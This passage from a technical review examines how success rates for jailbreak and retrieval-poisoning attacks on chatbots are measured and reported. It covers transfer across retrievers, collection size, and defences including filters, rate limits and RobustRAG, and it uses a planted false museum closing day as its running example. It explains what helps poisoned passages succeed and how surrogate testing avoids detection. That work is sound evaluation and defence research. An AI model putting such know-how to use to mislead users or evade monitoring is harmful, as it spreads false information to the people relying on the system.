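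Fresh tests remove this bias. The evaluator fixes the text, discards the results that led to its selection and tests it again, preferably with a judge that was not used in the search. If all 20 of 20 fresh tests succeed, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the text works at least 86% of the time. If the chatbot runs at a temperature of zero and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the fresh tests have to vary the wording of the question.

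Repeatability matters more for poisoned passages than for many jailbreaks. A user who wants forbidden information may need only one harmful reply, which they can save. A false page about the museum has to work for each person who asks, so if it works 20% of the time, it misleads about 20 of every 100. Hughes and colleagues found a 20% repeat rate for successful jailbreaks, which would be a serious limitation for an attacker who wants to mislead the public.

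*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies per goal rather than stopping at the first. If 22% of accepted replies are genuine successes and the judge's errors are independent, a set of ten contains at least one genuine success 92% of the time. Shared errors would make the gain smaller. Collecting more replies makes it more certain that the attack reached the goal at least once, but it doesn't test repeatability if each reply came from a different text.

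### Time to the first success

Some studies report the average number of attempts to the first success to show how early successes came. This average is misleading if it excludes goals that the attack never reached. Suppose one attacker reaches two goals out of ten, both on the first attempt. A second attacker reaches the same two on the first attempt and six more on the fifth. Their averages are 1 and 4, so the second attacker appears to need four times as many attempts, although it reaches at least as many goals at every budget.

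*SIR* (2026), an attack on agents that operate a computer, uses this kind of average to compare itself with an earlier attack, MUZZLE. Both had ten tries per task. On the tasks where it eventually succeeded, SIR needed about half as many tries as MUZZLE needed on its own successes. The paper points out that MUZZLE succeeded mainly on the easiest tasks, so the average favours MUZZLE and, if anything, understates SIR's lead.

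*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a better method, taken from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. A run that ends without success is censored, meaning that its first success would have taken more attempts than the limit allowed, if it had come at all. Researchers count the run as a failure up to that limit and don't have to guess what would have happened next.

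Their attacks try to get an AI agent to carry out a harmful task over several turns. One attempt is a whole strategy with up to ten turns. The attacker has up to ten strategies per task and stops at the first success. The discovery curve, Dis(s), is the estimated share of tasks on which the attack has succeeded by strategy s:

$$\text{Dis}(s) = 1-\prod_{k\le s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

Here n_k is the number of runs that reach strategy k, and d_k is the number that succeed there for the first time.

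When every unsuccessful run continues to the same limit, this is ASR@B with each strategy counted as an attempt. The formula is useful when some runs end early. Suppose three of ten runs succeed at the first attempt, an outage ends two others after their first failure, and one of the remaining five succeeds at the second attempt. The estimate is 1 − (7/10)(4/5), or 44%. Counting the interrupted runs as failures would give 40%, and leaving them out would give 50%. The estimate assumes that the interruption was unrelated to the run's chance of success. An outage probably meets that condition, but an account suspension for suspicious queries may not.

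To reduce the curve to one number, Talokar and colleagues add up its values, which gives the area under it. They call this the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

$$\text{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{Dis}(s),$$

where S is the limit on strategies. With ten permitted attempts, an attack that finds 60% of the failures at once scores 10 × 0.6, or 6.0. An attack that finds the same 60% only on the last attempt scores 0.6. ASR is 60% for both.

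The RMJD is ambiguous on its own, since a score of 3.0 can mean 30% success at the first attempt and none later, or 60% success at the sixth. If every run stops at its first success or at the limit S, the average number of attempts, including failed runs, equals S − RMJD + ASR. For the two attacks discussed earlier, that is 4.6 and 10 attempts. Reporting this average with the ASR and the limit therefore gives the same information as reporting the RMJD with them, and the full curve gives more than either.

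The same framework can compare conditions by their hazard, the chance that an attempt succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. For the model Qwen3-Next, Talokar and colleagues estimated that the hazard in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times that in English for the same tasks. The method assumes that this ratio is the same at every attempt. Judging from the conversation logs, the hazard was lower in Telugu mainly because the agent used its tools less well, not because it refused more often.

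Talokar and colleagues also had people check the two judges in the loop. The judges were right 98% of the time when they reported a refusal and 99% of the time when they reported a completed step. Their mistakes are therefore less of a concern here than in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although the human review covered individual verdicts and a successful strategy has to pass several checks by the judges.

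### A discount for late success

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose to lower the success rate itself when an attack takes many steps. Each goal gets the score

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of additional steps after the first, N is the largest possible number of additional steps, and c sets the size of the penalty. With c = 0.2, an immediate success scores 1 and a success at the last step scores 0.8. The step-discounted success rate is the average over all goals.

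They tested PAIR, the rewriting attack of Chao and colleagues, with 20 iterations, and GCG with 250 steps.

| Target model | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, discounted | GCG, ASR | GCG, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17% | 13.6% | 54% | 45.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 24.8% | 46% | 39.00% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60% | 48.0% | 53% | 45.07% |

All three PAIR scores fall by exactly one fifth, the full penalty. A likely reason is that the software counted all 20 iterations for every run. The scores would also fall this much if every success had come at the last iteration, but that is hardly plausible for 108 successes on three models. Menon and Cheng define a rule that stops the attack at its first success, but they also report that PAIR used its whole budget. If they had recorded the iteration of the first success, a success in the third of 20 iterations would have scored 0.998. The published discounted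 PAIR scores are the ordinary success rates multiplied by 0.8, so they don't show how early the successes came.

Menon and Cheng interpret the drops of 3.4 to 12 percentage points as a sign that a step uses more resources in PAIR than in GCG. But each drop is a fifth of the success rate (3.4 of 17 and 12 of 60), so the drops vary only because the success rates do. The GCG discounts do vary as a share of the success rate, from about 15% to 16%. However, GCG also ran to its limit, and K is the step at which it found the text that its own optimisation measure ranked best. Its discount therefore reflects when the search found that text, not how many calls the target received.

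Even if the step counts were correct, the formula's score would depend on the step limit. A success after ten additional steps scores 0.95 if the limit is 20 but 0.998 if the limit is 100, although the target received the same number of calls. An evaluator could therefore raise a slow attack's score by permitting extra steps that the attack never uses. Failures also score zero whether they took one call or a hundred. A discovery curve requires no choice of penalty and shows the success rate at each limit.

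Miah and colleagues instead divide the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per success. This measure includes the effort spent on failed runs, but it becomes unstable when successes are rare. They report that their defence made the effort per success for the ICON attack about 122 times as high. That figure depends on two successes in 120 requests, and a third would have reduced it to roughly 80.

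### What a report must state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report states what counts as one attempt, how many attempts were allowed per goal, what ended a run and which attempt was scored. The report also has to state whether the percentage is of goals or of individual replies, and whether the averages include goals for which no attempt succeeded. If the attack ran several searches in parallel, the report should give their number alongside the limit on attempts.

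The report should state the exact definition of success, the judge's version and the judge's error rates on human-labelled replies from the same target and attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a final judge that didn't guide the search, and disclosing when the same model did both, as it did in part of their own study. They also recommend a baseline with the same number of tries. For a poisoned passage, this means asking the question just as often without the passage in the collection, because a chatbot that sometimes gets the closing day wrong by itself is more likely to do so at least once in 50 replies than in one. Repeating the complete experiment would show how much of a difference is due to chance, but Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

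A usable report of the result for the city's chatbot could be as short as the following. The attacker had up to 20 drafts of a planted passage for each of 100 questions, tested every draft on the chatbot and stopped at the first reply that the judge accepted. The judge accepted a reply for 22 questions at the first attempt, 41 within five and 64 within 20. Two people read the 64 replies and confirmed 55. When each of those 55 passages was tested 20 more times, 31 misled the chatbot at least 16 times. When each question was asked 20 times without a planted passage, the chatbot gave the false answer at least once for three questions. An operator who wants to know how many pages would regularly mislead visitors needs the figure of 31, although a headline of 64% would also be accurate.

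## Whether success in the test carries over to other systems

Repeated tests on one chatbot show how reliably a passage misleads that chatbot, but not whether it would mislead another. An attacker who can test only on a surrogate needs to know whether the passage would also mislead the target.

A full system is harder to mislead than a surrogate that reads only the draft, as in the loops of Zou and colleagues and of *ToxicRAG*. The retriever may not return the passage, or may return accurate passages with it. A visitor may word the question differently, and the target model may trust its own knowledge more than the surrogate did. For one planted passage, the success rate is roughly a product of two chances:

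$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The surrogate test bears only on the second chance.

### A different retriever or a different model

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports the effect of changing each component separately. The attacker planted one document per question in a collection of 361,000 passages and fitted each document to Contriever, an open retriever whose parameters the attacker knew. The researchers then replaced Contriever with other retrievers without changing the documents. A language model judged the answers.

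| Retriever in the target system | Planted document among the top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The attack success rate averages 39.3% over the five new retrievers, a drop of 18 percentage points. For each new retriever, it is about 61% of the rate at which the document ranks in the top ten, so the differences between retrievers come almost entirely from how often they return the document. Replacing the language model instead had a smaller effect, with the attack succeeding on 48.6% to 57.5% of questions across four models.

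The ASR of Zou and colleagues' passages fell much less when the retriever changed. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't fit the passages to any particular retriever. Across three retrievers, the ASR was 95–97% on Natural Questions, 99–100% on HotpotQA and 83–91% on MS-MARCO. But this attacker also planted five passages per question, so one or two could drop out of the results without much effect.

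A surrogate can be far smaller than the model it stands in for. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model without access to the target system, using a surrogate with only 0.6 billion parameters. With one planted passage per question, the attack succeeded on 86% to 92% of questions for every target model tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The target models read only three retrieved passages, which left little room for competing evidence.

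The facts a model has learned can protect it from attack, but only on some questions. In *SilentRetrieval*, about 18% of the failed attacks, or about 8% of all questions, concerned well-established facts such as the speed of light, and the model answered from what it had learned. A model is unlikely to have learned a city museum's closing day as firmly, so the city's chatbot would have little of this protection.

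### PoisonedRAG on other systems

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on a much larger collection, two more elaborate retrieval designs and an agent. All results below are for the black-box setting with five passages per question.

| Target system | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default system | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Wikipedia with 21,015,324 passages | 95% | 100% | 94% |
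| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent | 72% | 58% | 52% |

The large collection was English Wikipedia from December 2018, split into passages of 100 words. It offered almost no protection. The success rate for the MS-MARCO questions rose, perhaps because Wikipedia replaced a collection of web pages that Microsoft's search engine had found for such questions. The attacker's share of the retrieved passages also rose, from 89% to 95%.

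Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when it needs the retrieved passages and to criticise its own answers. CRAG adds a small evaluator that grades how relevant the passages are. In both systems the attacker's share of the retrieved passages was the same as in the default system, so the drop of 12 to 23 points in attack success came from the steps after retrieval. Zou and colleagues attribute the remaining success to the relevance of the planted passages. For example, a page with a false closing day is highly relevant to a question about the closing day.

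The agent chooses its own search terms, reads the results and can search again before it answers. The attacker prepared the passages for the original question, so they may rank lower in the agent's searches. This would explain why the success rate fell most on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article and so encourage several searches. This explanation is a guess, because Zou and colleagues report the attack's success rates against the agent but not how often the agent retrieved the planted passages.

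### When the collection grows

Collection size matters more when there is one planted document per question. *SilentRetrieval* tests this on Natural Questions by repeatedly adding Wikipedia passages to the collection.

| Passages in the collection | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 21 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document among the top ten | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| ASR | 59.8% | 53.4% | 46.2% | 41.5% |

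Making the collection of passages ten times larger lowered the attack's success rate by six or seven percentage points. A large collection therefore gives an operator some protection, but an attack that works on 41.5% of questions when the collection holds 21 million passages is still a serious problem.

The success rate fell faster than the retrieval rate. If it had fallen in proportion, it would have been about 51% at 21 million passages. The researchers suggest that genuine passages weaken the influence of the planted one even when the retriever returns both. Another possible reason is that the model received only the top five passages. A planted document that slipped from fourth place to eighth would still count as retrieved in the table, but the model would not receive it.

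*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites a reproduction by J. Lin (2026) in which attack success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Lin's work is a graduation project at Jinan University, published as software. The paper gives no success rates for it, so the citation supports the claim that success falls but doesn't show by how much. A fall is expected in this range, because a retriever that has to return five documents from a few dozen will include a planted one almost regardless of what the others contain.

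The LightRAG study's results show that an attack can fail on most questions even when the collection is small. The index held only 850 passages, and the system retrieved the planted text every time, even when the attacker had planted just one passage. Yet with five planted passages, the attack succeeded on only 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. The model could read up to 20 passages, along with descriptions from a graph of the building rules, so its input usually included the true value. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also newer than most of the others tested here. Answers that gave both the true and the false value didn't count as successes. The study did not test the attack on its larger collections.

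An attack's success can depend on the subject of the collection as well as its size. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested attack documents about computer security in two collections. It counts an attack as successful only if the planted documents come up together for the target question and mostly stay out of the results for harmless ones. In a collection from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the documents often stayed out of the results for harmless questions but came up together for the target question only 44% of the time, and 11% of the attacks succeeded. In FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, they always came up together, but they were so unlike the surrounding articles that they also appeared for 50–70% of harmless questions with related words, and none of the attacks succeeded. This was a pilot with only nine attacks, so the 11% is a single success. In a larger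 test on FEVER, three of 50 attacks succeeded.

### How large the collections in ToxicRAG were

*ToxicRAG*, published in September 2026, reports success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question. The researchers measured these rates on small samples of the usual collections. For each dataset, they chose 100 questions and indexed only the genuine passages that the dataset's creators had linked to those questions.

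| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the full collection | 2,681,468 | 5,233,329 | 8,841,823 |
| Genuine passages indexed | 115–127 | 200 | 9,139 |
| Planted documents indexed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Questions with a planted document in the top five | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ASR over four target models | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Nearly half of the documents in the Natural Questions index were false. The attacker had planted one document per question, but planted documents took more than two of the five retrieved places on average, because the retriever also returned documents planted for other questions. A planted document was almost certain to be retrieved in this setup, so the 86–91% figure provides little evidence about the retrieval condition.

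The sample still posed some difficulty for the attack. It kept the passages most likely to contain the true answer, so the target model often had to choose between a false source and a good one. But it left out the many other passages on the same subject that could have pushed the planted document out of the top five or supported the true answer.

MS-MARCO gives some idea of the effect of more competition, since its index had about 91 genuine passages for every question. When the retriever did return a planted document, the target models must have given the false answer more than nine times out of ten. The success rate was lower than on the other datasets because the retriever returned planted documents less often, not because the models were less likely to give the false answer after receiving one. Getting a planted document retrieved would probably be harder still in the full collection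 of 8.8 million passages.

The researchers also tested larger collections, with 1,000 to 100,000 HotpotQA passages. *ToxicRAG*'s success rate varied less over this range than that of an earlier one-document attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the largest of these collections is under 2% of the full one, and the researchers filled it with randomly chosen passages, most of which are unrelated to any of the questions. Zou and colleagues also found that a false claim gets retrieved almost automatically on HotpotQA, so MS-MARCO would have been a harder test.

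Two runs of what should be the same experiment also produced very different results. In the main results, the attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 88% of the Natural Questions sample, 80% of HotpotQA and 62% of MS-MARCO. In the later comparison of retrievers, the same model with the same retriever and settings gave 71%, 70% and 56%. These gaps of 6 to 17 points are mostly larger than *ToxicRAG*'s lead over the strongest rival attack, which was between 0 and 11 points. The researchers acknowledge that different attacks may have faced different questions, and they don't claim statistical significance. The experiment supports the claim that one document can often mislead these models once they read it, but it doesn't support a ranking of the attacks or an estimate of the success rate for a full collection.

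### Splitting and re-sorting documents

Many working systems process documents more than the experiments do. They split long documents into chunks before indexing them, which can cut a planted text in two. They may also use a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks before they reach the language model.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared systems with and without splitting and reranking. Without these steps, the method of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 84–93% of questions across six models and three datasets. With them, it succeeded on 12–17%. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed for systems with these steps still succeeded on 89–96%, so splitting and reranking stopped most texts that were not designed to get past them but did not protect against attacks in general.

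Other studies found much smaller effects from reranking alone. In *SilentRetrieval*, a reranker lowered the success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. Hu and colleagues report that reranking had a limited effect on all the attacks they tested. Their own attack succeeded on 78% of questions with reranking, compared with 88% in their default system.

The fall to 12–17% is probably due in large part to the particular set-up. At the smallest chunk size, 128 characters or about 20 words, the best chunk of a typical planted document kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. Hardly any passage of the kind Zou and colleagues wrote would fit in a chunk that small. The high starting rates are also generous, because they count replies that give both the false answer and the correct one. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, 88% of replies contained the false answer and 33% the correct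 one, so at least a fifth contained both. The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Nie and colleagues write that their own attack stays above 91% over a range of settings, but their table shows about 71% for one of them.

Hu and colleagues also found that splitting weakens earlier attacks, so the direction of the result is credible. For the city's chatbot, this means that a test on whole documents can give the wrong result for a system that splits them. The test can overstate or understate the risk, since an operator who tests only with older attacks may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

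### When the attacker doesn't know the exact question

Critics of these experiments object that most attackers don't know in advance what a user will type. Chen and colleagues compared the assumptions behind twelve earlier attacks and variants. Six require the attacker to know the exact question, and five require its topic or a set of likely questions. The remaining one requires neither, but the attacker must know the retriever's parameters and the other documents in the collection.

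*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* puts the objection more strongly. It argues that an attacker who depends on the exact question would have to watch conversations as they happen, then write and plant a text before the system answers. An operator could stop this just by freezing the collection for a while. The argument is convincing for unusual or private questions, but much less so for a museum's closing day, because anyone can guess that visitors will ask about it and plant a page in advance.

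An attacker who guesses what users will ask still needs the planted passages to work when the question is worded differently. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times and left the planted passages unchanged.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, original wording | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| ASR, reworded | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| Attacker's share of retrieved passages, original wording | 96% | 100% | 89% |
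| Attacker's share of retrieved passages, reworded | 83% | 100% | 70% |

The success rate fell by only 6 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, it fell even though the retriever returned as many planted passages as before, so the wording also affected how the model answered.

Hu and colleagues found a much larger loss for earlier attacks, whose success rates fell by 40–50% when users reworded the questions. Much of the difference is probably due to the smaller write budget, since these attackers had one passage per question instead of five, and the attack failed if that passage dropped out of the results. The success rate of their own attacker model, which they trained on several wordings of each question, fell by only 7%.

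The attack by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that an attacker can succeed without the exact question. It used generated questions and still succeeded in 59% of the biomedical trials. The attacker did not have the question's wording but did know its subject, having chosen which fact to falsify and started from a genuine document about it.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a variant in which a planted passage also produces the false answer for related questions that the attacker had not chosen. The number of target questions in an experiment can therefore understate how many users would receive a false answer.

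### Evidence from deployed systems

These experiments all ran on systems that the researchers had built or copied for the purpose. Zou and colleagues used their own Wikipedia chatbot. *ToxicRAG* submitted no planted document to a public search engine, a commercial RAG system or any other live service, and *SilentRetrieval* poisoned no real knowledge base. This is the right choice ethically, but it means that their success rates do not measure how well the attacks would work on deployed products.

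Some experiments include commercial parts. The retrievers in *SilentRetrieval* included services from OpenAI and Cohere, and the LightRAG study used a commercial DeepSeek model. That study also cites work by Zeng (2025) on application frameworks in actual use, where ordinary-looking reference texts led to harmful answers in most attempts with five open models. A live service may add filters, other sources and editorial checks that a framework on a researcher's computer lacks.

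OpenAI's automated tests of its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent come closer to an attack on a real product, but the company was attacking its own system, and it used prompt injections rather than false claims. None of this work documents an outsider repeatedly rewriting a false passage and testing it against a live chatbot.

Such a case would be hard to recognise. If the city's chatbot told visitors that the museum closes on Tuesdays and cited a planted page, that would show that the false text had reached the model and changed its answer, but not how many drafts the attacker had tried. An operator could detect testing on the chatbot itself by comparing the page's edit history with the query log. But if the attacker had done all the testing on a surrogate, the records would look the same as if the page had been written on the first try.

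## Defences and how they change the attacker's costs

An operator who can't see the attacker's tests can still intervene at four points: when someone queries the chatbot, when a text enters the collection, when the retriever selects passages, and when the model turns those passages into an answer. A defence at each point limits a different resource for the attacker.

| Where the defence acts | Examples | What the attacker needs more of | Effect on an attacker who tests only on a surrogate |
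|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target model | Rate limits, detection of repeated probing | Calls to the target | None |
| Document collection | Source checks, filtering, tracing | Permission to write | The passage may not get in, or may not stay |
| Retrieval | Rewording, reranking, filtering | Passages that rank highly | The passage may not reach the model |
| Answer | Comparing sources, answering from each one separately | Passages that make the same claim | The model may not repeat the claim |

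### Limits on access to the target model

A rate limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make on the target. In the sample report on the city's chatbot, the judge counted 64 successes within 20 drafts and 41 within the first five. A limit of five calls per question would therefore have prevented more than a third of the successes.

Operators can also look for repeated probing. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several detectors that protect classifiers. One checks each account's queries for series of near-copies. Another, Blacklight, compares fingerprints computed from overlapping pieces of each query. A third counts how often an account sends inputs on which the classifier is almost evenly split between two labels. Detectors that rely on similarity can flag harmless users, such as someone submitting successive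 images from a security camera.

AdvGuard, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), applies the same idea to language models. It links similar queries in a graph of limited size and classifies the linked groups, because some attacks are detectable only across a series of queries. But it is designed to catch people trying to extract the developer's hidden instructions. Honest visitors also ask about the closing day, so the operator would have to compare the queries with the page's edit history to catch someone testing a false closing day.

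None of this affects testing on a surrogate, because loops like those of Zou and colleagues and *ToxicRAG* leave no queries to detect. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' work makes only six queries, about as many as a curious visitor might, and does all the rewriting on its own models.

The experiments of Xi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an access limit could achieve. Training on the target succeeded on 81% of questions. Cutting off access completely would have prevented this training, but the method of Zou and colleagues would still have worked on 46%. The operator needs other defences for those questions.

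### Checks on the document collection

An attacker controls what a planted passage says, but not always where it appears to come from. *RAGSentinel* argues that a defence based only on wording tests exactly what the attacker controls. Checks on the source avoid this problem, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists them as a separate layer from filters on retrieved passages. The city could, for instance, accept opening hours only from pages that museum staff maintain. An attacker would then need a staff account, no matter how many drafts had passed on a surrogate. However, the city would miss accurate information on other pages and would still be exposed to insiders.

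There is little evidence on how well source checks work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, gave each source a trust score, but in their data the source's identity alone perfectly separated planted passages from genuine ones, so they do not count the trust results as evidence of detection. A real collection would include sources that are usually but not always right, and accounts that an attacker has taken over.

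Delaying when edits appear in the index would also slow the attacker, but only for tests on the target. If the city updated the index once a day, an attacker who rewrites after each failure would need ten days for ten rounds of feedback. The delay would also give staff time to find the edit, but visitors would have to wait for genuine corrections.

Filters that examine the text itself have done badly in some tests. Zou and colleagues removed duplicate texts by comparing their hashes, short codes that are the same for identical texts. The attack success rate stayed at 97%, 99% and 91% on the three datasets. They also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the genuine ones.

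If a planted passage gets past these checks, the operator can still trace a false answer back to it. Zou and colleagues object that checking the retrieved texts by hand after every wrong answer takes a lot of time, since most systems also make mistakes for other reasons. RAGForensics, an earlier defence described in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), automates part of this work by having a language model judge the retrieved texts in several rounds.

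Tracing can begin only after someone notices the false answer, and the attack leaves few other signs. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, planted passages came up for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who monitors the chatbot's average accuracy would probably see no change, even if every visitor who asked about the museum got the wrong day.

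### Changing what the retriever returns

A planted passage has to rank highly for a particular question, so a system can defend itself by rewording the question before it searches. In the rewording test described earlier, this cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. When the attacker knew the retriever's parameters, the ASR fell from 97% to 93% on Natural Questions, from 94% to 86% on HotpotQA and from 90% to 81% on MS-MARCO. Rewording therefore prevents a small share of the attacks and requires one more model call per question.

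Retrieving more passages helps more. Zou and colleagues raised the number from five to 50, so that the attacker's five passages made up about a tenth of what the model read. On HotpotQA, the ASR fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for a tenth of the passages, perhaps because many of the other 45 didn't contain the answer. The model also has to read about ten times as much text for every question, including the vast majority that nobody is attacking. The ASR rose again when the researchers planted more passages, so an attacker with a larger write budget can recover some of the loss.

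Reranking the retrieved documents has had mixed results as a defence. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that it can strongly reduce the success of earlier attacks, but *SilentRetrieval* and Hu and colleagues found a modest or limited effect.

Filters can also remove suspicious passages after retrieval, before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym ran several filters on the passages that Zou and colleagues published for Natural Questions, using 40 test questions and ten retrieved passages per question. The times are averages over all their tests on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

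| Filter | What it looks for | Poisoned passages missed | Genuine passages blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Surprising text | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 s |
| RAGuard | Uneven perplexity, unusual similarity to the question | 19% | 6.5% | 0.5 s |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.02 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 0% | 15% | 0.1 s |
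| Contradiction check | Passages that disagree | 94% | 46% | 7.3 s |

RAGuard is the filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. Two of the five filters, TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender, look very good here, and they also did well when Kumar and Sahaym ran the developers' own code instead of their reconstruction. In that run, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12% of the genuine ones, and RAGDefender removed 88% and 5%. However, the attacker had planted five passages per question, and a filter that looks for groups of similar passages needs a separate test with only one planted passage.

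Kumar and Sahaym then changed one thing about how the planted passages were built, leaving the false claims as they were. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, but RAGuard now missed 76% of them instead of 19%. RAGDefender missed 17% and TrustRAG's first stage 7%. RAGuard had apparently been detecting a pattern produced by one research team's software more than anything an attack requires. At least eight of the 21 published defence evaluations in the paper's survey used passages built in the original way, so their detection rates may be too high for the same reason.

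The widest evaluation in the survey covered 13 attacks and seven defences, and Kumar and Sahaym cite it for the finding that content filters had a negligible effect on optimised attacks. This finding is hard to reconcile with the lower miss rates in the table unless a filter's performance depends heavily on the attack and the collection. TrustRAG's first stage, for example, blocked 15% of the genuine passages from Natural Questions but 67% of those from a collection of financial reports. An operator would have to measure both error rates, for missed attacks and for blocked genuine passages, on the collection the filter is meant to protect.

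### Letting the model weigh conflicting passages

If a false passage reaches the model along with true ones, the outcome depends on how the model handles the conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested three defences that act at this stage, each against five attacks with one planted passage per question. InstructRAG has the model reason explicitly about the evidence before it answers. Paraphrasing rewrites the retrieved passages, not the question. ASTUTE compares the passages with what the model learned in training, resolves the conflicts and combines the rest into an answer. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model.

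| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | Paraphrasing | ASTUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Zou and colleagues | 34% | 31% | 37% | 15% |
| CorruptRAG | 65% | 57% | 58% | 35% |
| Prompt injection | 49% | 46% | 45% | 29% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 59% | 60% | 13% |
| Method of Zhao and colleagues | 82% | 71% | 63% | 30% |

CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and AuthChain are both attacks that use a single document. ASTUTE lowered the success rates of all five attacks, with the largest drop for AuthChain, from 58% to 13%. It also lowered every rate on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Across the 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the average success rate fell from 51% to 24%.

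The other two defences made little difference, with average success rates of 47% for InstructRAG and 46% for paraphrasing. Each raised the success rate in five of the 15 combinations. With 100 questions per dataset, most of those rises and many of the falls are small enough to be chance.

The 24% average may be too optimistic for the city's chatbot. Tan and colleagues point out that defences like ASTUTE recognise a false passage by comparing it with what the model learned in training, and are less effective on subjects the training data barely covered, which probably include a city museum's hours. The training data can also be out of date, in which case the same comparison could count against a true passage about a recent change.

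### Isolate-then-aggregate answering

When a model reads all the retrieved passages at once, a single passage can determine its answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers from each passage separately. The system then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one of them.

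1. The retriever returns ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time with only one of the passages. It can also reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer.
3. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
4. The software discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
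5. The model answers the question once more, using only the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

If n of the ten passages produced an answer, the threshold is

$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\; 3).$$

Suppose six passages produce an answer to the question about the museum, five of them "Monday" and the planted one "Tuesday". The threshold is 1.2, so "Tuesday", with a count of one, drops out and the model can only answer "Monday". With only four answers for Monday and one for Tuesday, the threshold is exactly 1, so both words remain and the model has to choose between them without any sources. A city website may well have fewer than five pages that state the museum's hours, so this is a limitation for local facts. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only makes sense when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, and add that a person who had only the passages would face the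 same difficulty.

The method's advantage is that researchers can prove when it will withstand an attack. The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where each passage gets one vote. If the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead by at least two votes, one planted passage can't change the result, whatever it says. For keywords, the software works out which would always survive, which could never survive, and which the attacker could keep or remove. It then runs the last step with every possible combination of surviving keywords and certifies the question only if the final answer is right each time.

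A larger query budget doesn't help the attacker on a certified question, because the guarantee covers every text the planted passage could contain, even if the attacker knows the complete system. Such a question is an impossible goal in the sense used for success curves, so the share of certified questions caps the attacker's success rate, however many attempts are made. Neither a rate limit nor a filter with a known miss rate provides such a cap.

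Xiang and colleagues certified 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a current-events dataset, with Mistral 7B as the target model and one corrupted passage out of ten. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, they certified 31%. Attacks on the remaining questions may still fail, but the defence doesn't guarantee it. When they planted one passage using the method of Zou and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 80% of the RealtimeQA questions without the defence and on 15% with it.

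To calculate the certificate, the evaluator needs the correct answer and an uncorrupted set of passages, so an operator can't certify the reply to a visitor's new question. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer as text, so a reply that names both days would pass. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows. Nothing is certified when five out of ten passages are planted, and five is the write budget in the default attack of Zou and colleagues.

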